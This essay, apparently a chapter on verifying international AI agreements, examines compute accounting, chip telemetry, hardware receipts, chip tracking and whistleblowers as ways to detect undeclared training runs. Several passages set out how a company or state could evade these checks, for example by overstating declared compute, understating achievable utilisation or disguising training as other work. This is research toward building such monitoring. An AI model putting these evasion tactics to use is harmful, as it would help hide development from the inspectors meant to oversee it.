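Spending shows roughly how much computing goes into work other than training released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The final training runs of the models it released took 9.6% of that, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

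These estimates have wide margins. The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, also had to guess the size of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest figures give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. Denain and Wu caution that they measured money instead of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the operations was probably larger than their share of the spending.

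Much of the other 90% paid for small experiments rather than hidden models, and no agreement would require a company to list those experiments one by one. But that spending bought so much computing that a single run could be hidden in it. One per cent of it is about $45 million, which buys 22.5 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold.

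The sums have grown since then. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to all computing for 2026, including serving customers, which is roughly three times its total computing budget for 2025.

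## What could find undeclared training if weights cannot?

An inspector can look for undeclared training through compute accounting. A hidden model may leave no trace in a declared one, but the chips that trained it could not do other work at the same time. The inspector compares the work a party's chips could have done with the work it has declared, and the difference is the most computation any hidden run could have used. Baker and colleagues prefer compute accounting to tracking electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space to track.

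### The calculation

Compute accounting has four steps:

1. Count the party's chips.
2. Estimate how much work they could have done in a given period.
3. Subtract the declared work that the inspector has verified.
4. Compare the remainder, allowing for error, with the smallest undeclared run that would break the rules.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a training run achieves only a fraction of the peak, called the utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the work the chips can do in 90 days is:

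10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company declares 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspector verifies all of it. That leaves about 0.5 × 10²⁵ of the estimated total unexplained. If that total could be off by 10%, or 0.3 × 10²⁵, the true remainder is at most about 0.8 × 10²⁵, so the company can't have hidden a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on these chips. This holds even for a model that no test on declared weights could detect because the company kept it apart from everything it declared.

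With 100,000 chips, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a 10% error is 3.1 × 10²⁵. Even if the company accounts for the whole estimated total, the error is large enough to hide three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. To rule out even one such run, the inspector would have to know the total to within about 3%. For a million chips, the margin would be 0.3%.

Dividing the account into smaller parts doesn't solve this problem. If the inspector treats the 100,000 chips as ten separate clusters, a hidden run spread evenly across them needs only 10²⁴ FLOP from each, well within each cluster's margin. The same applies to dividing the 90 days into weeks. Smaller parts would help if their errors were independent and tended to cancel out, but a wrong assumption about utilisation affects every cluster and week in the same direction.

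Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction. The same fraction becomes more dangerous over time, because companies acquire more chips, and better algorithms get more out of each operation.

### Uncertain utilisation and repeated work

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to establish. Suppose the company's engineers can reach 50% while the inspector believes 40% is the limit. The chips can then do 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which leaves 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the declared work. The company could run its declared training at full speed, report that it took longer, and train a hidden model in the time saved.

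The inspector could avoid guessing by assuming that the chips always ran at their peak speed. But the total would then be 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and honest companies would have an unexplained remainder five times the size of the run in question.

Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that ran more slowly than necessary. To recognise it, the inspector has to know how fast that work could have run on that cluster. They list estimating this speed among the open research problems.

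Repeated operations cause a similar difficulty. Calculating how to adjust a network's weights during training requires the network's earlier intermediate results. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so developers sometimes discard them and calculate them again. Full recomputation adds about 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, so the chips do about a third more work than the formula C ≈ 6ND implies.

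Suppose the company declares a model that took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula and says it used full recomputation. The chips would have performed 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, leaving 0.3 × 10²⁵ of the total. If the company actually stored the intermediate results, it had 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to spare, enough for the hidden run. The finished weights are the same with or without recomputation, apart from rounding, so the inspector would need the training code and a way to confirm that the company ran it.

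### Overstated compute as cover

A party can also hide a training run by overstating the compute used for a declared one. Suppose a company used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its declared model and 10²⁵ to train a secret one, but reports 2.6 × 10²⁵ for the declared model. The inspector can examine the declared model, and the reported figure accounts for the compute used in both runs.

Weight forensics can help to test completeness here because the inspector has the model that the false entry describes, and correcting the entry exposes the missing work. In the example, reducing the declared figure from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ raises the unexplained remainder from 0.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁵. The exaggeration is evidence of an undeclared run only if the inspector also has an independent total for the chips.

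The inspector doesn't need great precision for this. If the declared model has 200 billion parameters, the company's figure implies about 22 trillion training tokens, but the true number was about 13 trillion. By the formula in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, the longer training would increase the damage from rounding the weights by about 29%. That formula is unproven on models this large, so re-running parts of the training from the company's records would be much stronger evidence.

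A compute threshold gives a company a reason to understate its training, while compute accounting gives it a reason to overstate it. If both rules apply, each makes the other harder to evade. A company that underreports its training by 10²⁵ FLOP to stay below a threshold leaves another 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained.

Forensics can check only the entries that produced a model. Much of a company's computing goes into answering customers' queries, which leaves no new weights to examine. The inspector could re-run a random sample of the answers if the company kept the inputs and the sampling was fair. Baker and colleagues also suggest sanity checks. For example, a major AI company that reported spending $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would attract suspicion.

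### Recognising training from chip readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether an inspector could tell training from other work without seeing a model, its data or its code. It uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip.

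Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of graphics processor (GPU), the chip most used for AI. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, AI models answering queries, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, to detect whether a GPU was training a model.

On runs it had not seen before, the classifier detected 98.9% of training and falsely flagged 3.06% of other work. It made each decision from about 30 seconds of readings. A GPU that only answers queries produces 2,880 such stretches a day, so it would set off about 88 false alarms daily if errors were spread evenly. An inspector would therefore have to look for GPUs that kept triggering alarms for hours. Some false alarms would probably remain, since a workload that resembles training for 30 seconds may well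 resemble it all day.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested deliberate evasion over five rounds. In each round, they devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The disguises changed how busy the GPU appeared, reduced its memory use, imitated other work or mixed training with it. To measure how well the classifier handled an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family of disguises out of its training and tested the classifier on that family.

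The classifier did worst against an evader who had studied its previous version. It detected 43–87% of this evader's disguises when it had learned from similar disguises but not the one being tested. When training was spread over several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6% of unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the higher rate to the distinctive traffic between GPUs, which an evader also has to conceal. They expect energy use to remain informative too, because training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the same model.

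Their largest machines had eight GPUs, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. The extra traffic in a large cluster might make training easier to recognise, but the study doesn't establish this. The results also assume the readings are genuine. A company that controls its own machines could falsify the readings, so the method requires hardware that protects and signs them and prevents changes to the monitoring program. Rahman and Tajdari describe these requirements but did not build the hardware.

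The classifier detects training but not whether the company declared it. It could expose a secret run logged as customer queries, but not one on GPUs that the company had openly assigned to training. For those GPUs, the inspector still has to check how much computation the declared model took.

### Hardware receipts

A hardware receipt is a signed statement about the work a chip has done. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing the two in a tamper-proof case. The second processor would sit between the chip and everything else, where it could read the data and instructions passing in both directions. Any attempt to open the case would trigger the erasure of the secret key used to sign receipts.

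The processors could combine their records into one statement about a whole cluster. They might certify that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. They might also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above the limit on a particular set of chips. The second statement concerns completeness because it covers every run on those chips, declared or not, though it doesn't cover chips outside the set.

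O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider similar devices in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers. They propose that the hardware report how the chips in a cluster are connected as well as how much work they did, which would help an inspector recognise a single large run divided among many machines. They identify protection against physical tampering by well-resourced states as a major unsolved problem.

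The security record of existing chips is a reason for caution. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. In 2024, people found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies. Many such flaws cannot be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead attach separate verification equipment, such as power meters or devices that sample the data passing between machines, and both sides could examine the designs. To keep the margin of error small, inspectors might need one device per chip, and Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One device per rack of machines would be cheaper but less precise.

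*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to prevent large training runs instead of measuring them. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering text queries does. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but limit the speed of each group's connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't share training updates fast enough to work together on a large run. Inspectors then wouldn't need an exact account of each group's work, although better methods of training across slow connections would make these limits less effective.

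### Sampling chips

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that each record came from a declared training run.

Sampling chips can reveal a hidden run when compute accounting is too imprecise to do so. In the example with 100,000 chips, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,200 chips for the full 90 days. An inspector who picked 100 chips at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of those. With a million chips in total, the inspector would need to pick about 930 for a 95% chance.

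These figures assume that every chip used in the hidden run has a record of it, and that the owner can't erase or forge that record. A company could move the run among many chips so that each worked on it only briefly. More chips would then have taken part, but some might have finished before saving a record.

Like sampling declared models, this method fails if the company can leave the 3,200 chips off the list the inspector samples from.

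### Chips the inspector does not know about

All the methods so far apply to known chips, so the inspector needs another source of information about unknown ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 survey, divides ten possible methods by the access they require. Some need little or no help from the suspected country, some need its permission, and some depend on rules about the hardware.

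*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of mainly searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a party could put a data centre almost anywhere or divide a training run among several small ones. Factory records also give the inspector a list that the chips' eventual owner didn't write. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the report, says in a shorter *Summary* that inspectors could begin counting chips in person almost immediately if countries gave them access.

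Tracking would have to be thorough, because at the speed assumed above, about 800 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is roughly one in 2,000 of the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. Rather than visit every chip, inspectors could ask owners to produce a random sample from the factory's list. If one in 2,000 chips were missing, a sample of 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A chip might be missing because its owner lost, scrapped or resold it without keeping proper records, so each missing chip would need an explanation.

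Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the server's request must have come from within 300 km of the server. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's signing key and use it to reply from somewhere else.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to establish where they went. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men in 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. When a chip is used through the cloud, a tracker would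 show it where its owner said it was, so the inspector would have to ask the cloud company who had used it and for what.

Satellite images can reveal buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat, but they work best for very large sites. A site with 3,200 H100s needs roughly 4 or 5 megawatts, including cooling and networking, and many factories use as much. A state could also put the site underground or inside another industrial building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images, power data and public reports as supplements. But they point out that hiding a site can create other evidence. For example, few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so a state that hired one would add people who could reveal the project.

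### People who know

Large projects are hard to keep secret. The published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors, those for Meta's Llama 3 name 529, and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254. These lists probably leave out many builders, suppliers and maintenance workers. If 300 people knew about a secret run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them did would be 95%. If only 20 carefully chosen people knew, the chance would be 18%.

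Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read parts of their employer's declaration in confidence. An engineer who had spent three months on a training run could then notice if it was missing. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a company or state to keep potential whistleblowers away. Even employees who did not mean to reveal anything could do so in interviews, if their accounts of the same cluster disagreed.

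Intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspected party's cooperation, and they provided many of the leads in the nuclear cases, but other countries may not be able to verify what an agency tells them. Nobody knows how reliable any of these sources would be against a state that vetted and watched its staff. Automation could weaken all of them, since a secret project that used AI systems in place of engineers would have fewer people who could reveal it.

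### Nuclear tools and embedded evaluators

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. It discusses three in detail and rates how feasible each would be.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Searchable collection of news, research papers, patents, company announcements and hardware shipments | High |
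| Voluntary reports | Extra disclosures by developers, such as summaries of compute use | Medium |
| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The IAEA's database automatically collects new items twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. The hardware inventory gets a low rating because it would require a central body with the power to demand it.

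Compute accounting begins with that inventory. The public database would be much easier to build and could provide leads on unknown sites or suspicious purchases, but it could not supply the total from which an inspector subtracts declared work. Krawec is rating how feasible each tool is in the near term, so a low rating doesn't mean the tool would be ineffective. She also recommends comparing information from several independent sources, as the IAEA does. A hardware list would be more convincing if it agreed with shipping records and inspectors' counts.

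In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, so they would be better placed to find undeclared training than outsiders who test public products.

How closely evaluators resemble nuclear inspectors depends on what they may examine. If a company gives them only models to test, they can check only what it says about those models. Nuclear inspectors had similarly limited access at Tuwaitha in Iraq. If evaluators can also read the records of every job on every cluster, compare them with purchases of chips and power, and question staff they choose, they can begin to check whether the company has declared all its training.

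Evaluators would still lack the legal position of nuclear inspectors, because their access depends on voluntary promises rather than a treaty. An evaluator who found 50,000 unexplained chip-days would need somewhere to report them and a rule entitling someone to an explanation.

### Access that exposes secrets

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, each country would need information about the other's chips, networks and workloads. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its training.

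In Daley's account, a state that fears espionage restricts access. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the state's fear of espionage. AI makes this worse because it can draw new conclusions from old data. Even a series of brief certificates might reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments.

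Daley compares compute accounting with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they might mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but not how much of that risk a government should accept. Compute accounting might likewise show that a company could have hidden at most 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but governments would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

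He also notes that a discovery made after a model has been trained and copied comes too late to be a warning. In the first example, all 10,000 chips together could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 29 days. An inspector who balanced the accounts every 90 days might learn of the run two months after it ended. Continuous monitoring would be quicker but would produce more data for the other side to analyse.

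The best answer to the espionage problem is to let the inspector ask questions without receiving the underlying data. Baker and colleagues describe a small data centre for this purpose. The inspector would supply and guard the machines so the company could not rig them, while the company would control everything that left the building. The company could bring in its weights, code and logs. The machines would then run the agreed tests and release only a short result, such as whether the unexplained computation was below 10²⁵ FLOP. Four such answers a year would reveal very little about how the company trains its models.

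A failed test would be harder to handle, because the inspector would want to know why it failed. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a limited number of further answers, or having an AI auditor investigate inside the data centre and then erasing its memory. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In his view, no one has yet proven that this can be done against a rival state. He also accepts that some information will always leak, and that no procedure can stop intelligence agencies from combining it with what they already have.

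Confidential checking answers part of Daley's objection in principle, because it can limit what the official channel reveals. Governments will still disagree about how much doubt to accept.

### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control and call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. One model can draft a legal document, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, while courts and laws hold American companies to it. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and cloud access, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

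Their point about a model's many uses is a serious objection to rules about how people use models. It is a weaker objection to a rule about training, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes the same number of operations whatever the model is for. They say computing time can't be inspected or capped either, but they don't argue against the specific methods of measuring it.

Their own policy of denial also depends on knowing where chips go, because the smuggling and cloud access they describe would undermine it as well as a treaty. But leaks would harm a treaty more. If China obtained 800 chips illegally, the United States would keep nearly all of its lead in computing, but those chips might be enough for a training run that a strict agreement prohibited.

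The argument about unequal enforcement is stronger. If one side's courts, journalists and employees would expose a violation and the other's would not, the same agreement binds the first side more tightly. Technical checks on chips could narrow that difference because they don't rely on local courts or a free press. Until such checks work against a determined state, Dodge and Hochberg have good reason not to rely on an agreement that needs them. Daley recognises a related limit, that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well it worked.

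### What remains unbuilt

| Method | What it could find | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person | Chips missing from declared sites | Permission to enter |
| Re-running declared work | Invented or exaggerated entries | Data centres that both sides trust, and better tests for forged records |
| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared work on known chips | Suitable devices, and reliable estimates of the best possible utilisation |
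| Telemetry | Training logged as other work | Protected readings, and tests on large clusters |
| Hardware receipts | Undeclared work on chips fitted with the device | Hardware that resists tampering by a state |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips that may be at unknown sites | A registry, and the whereabouts of chips already sold |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any of these violations | Evidence of how often they would succeed |

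Inspectors could use the first and last methods soon, but the others need research, new equipment or both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed second processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues warn that early versions might have weaker security and support only simple rules.

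Research budgets have been small. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for these processors in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of hardware methods in 2025. As of early 2025, most of the problems they list had received little or no work.

Joint testing could begin before any treaty. Scientists spent two decades developing monitoring methods for a nuclear test ban, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted much of their work. Daley thinks AI monitoring must be developed faster. He suggests that laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies start with short, repeated exercises, run separately in each country if necessary, to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.
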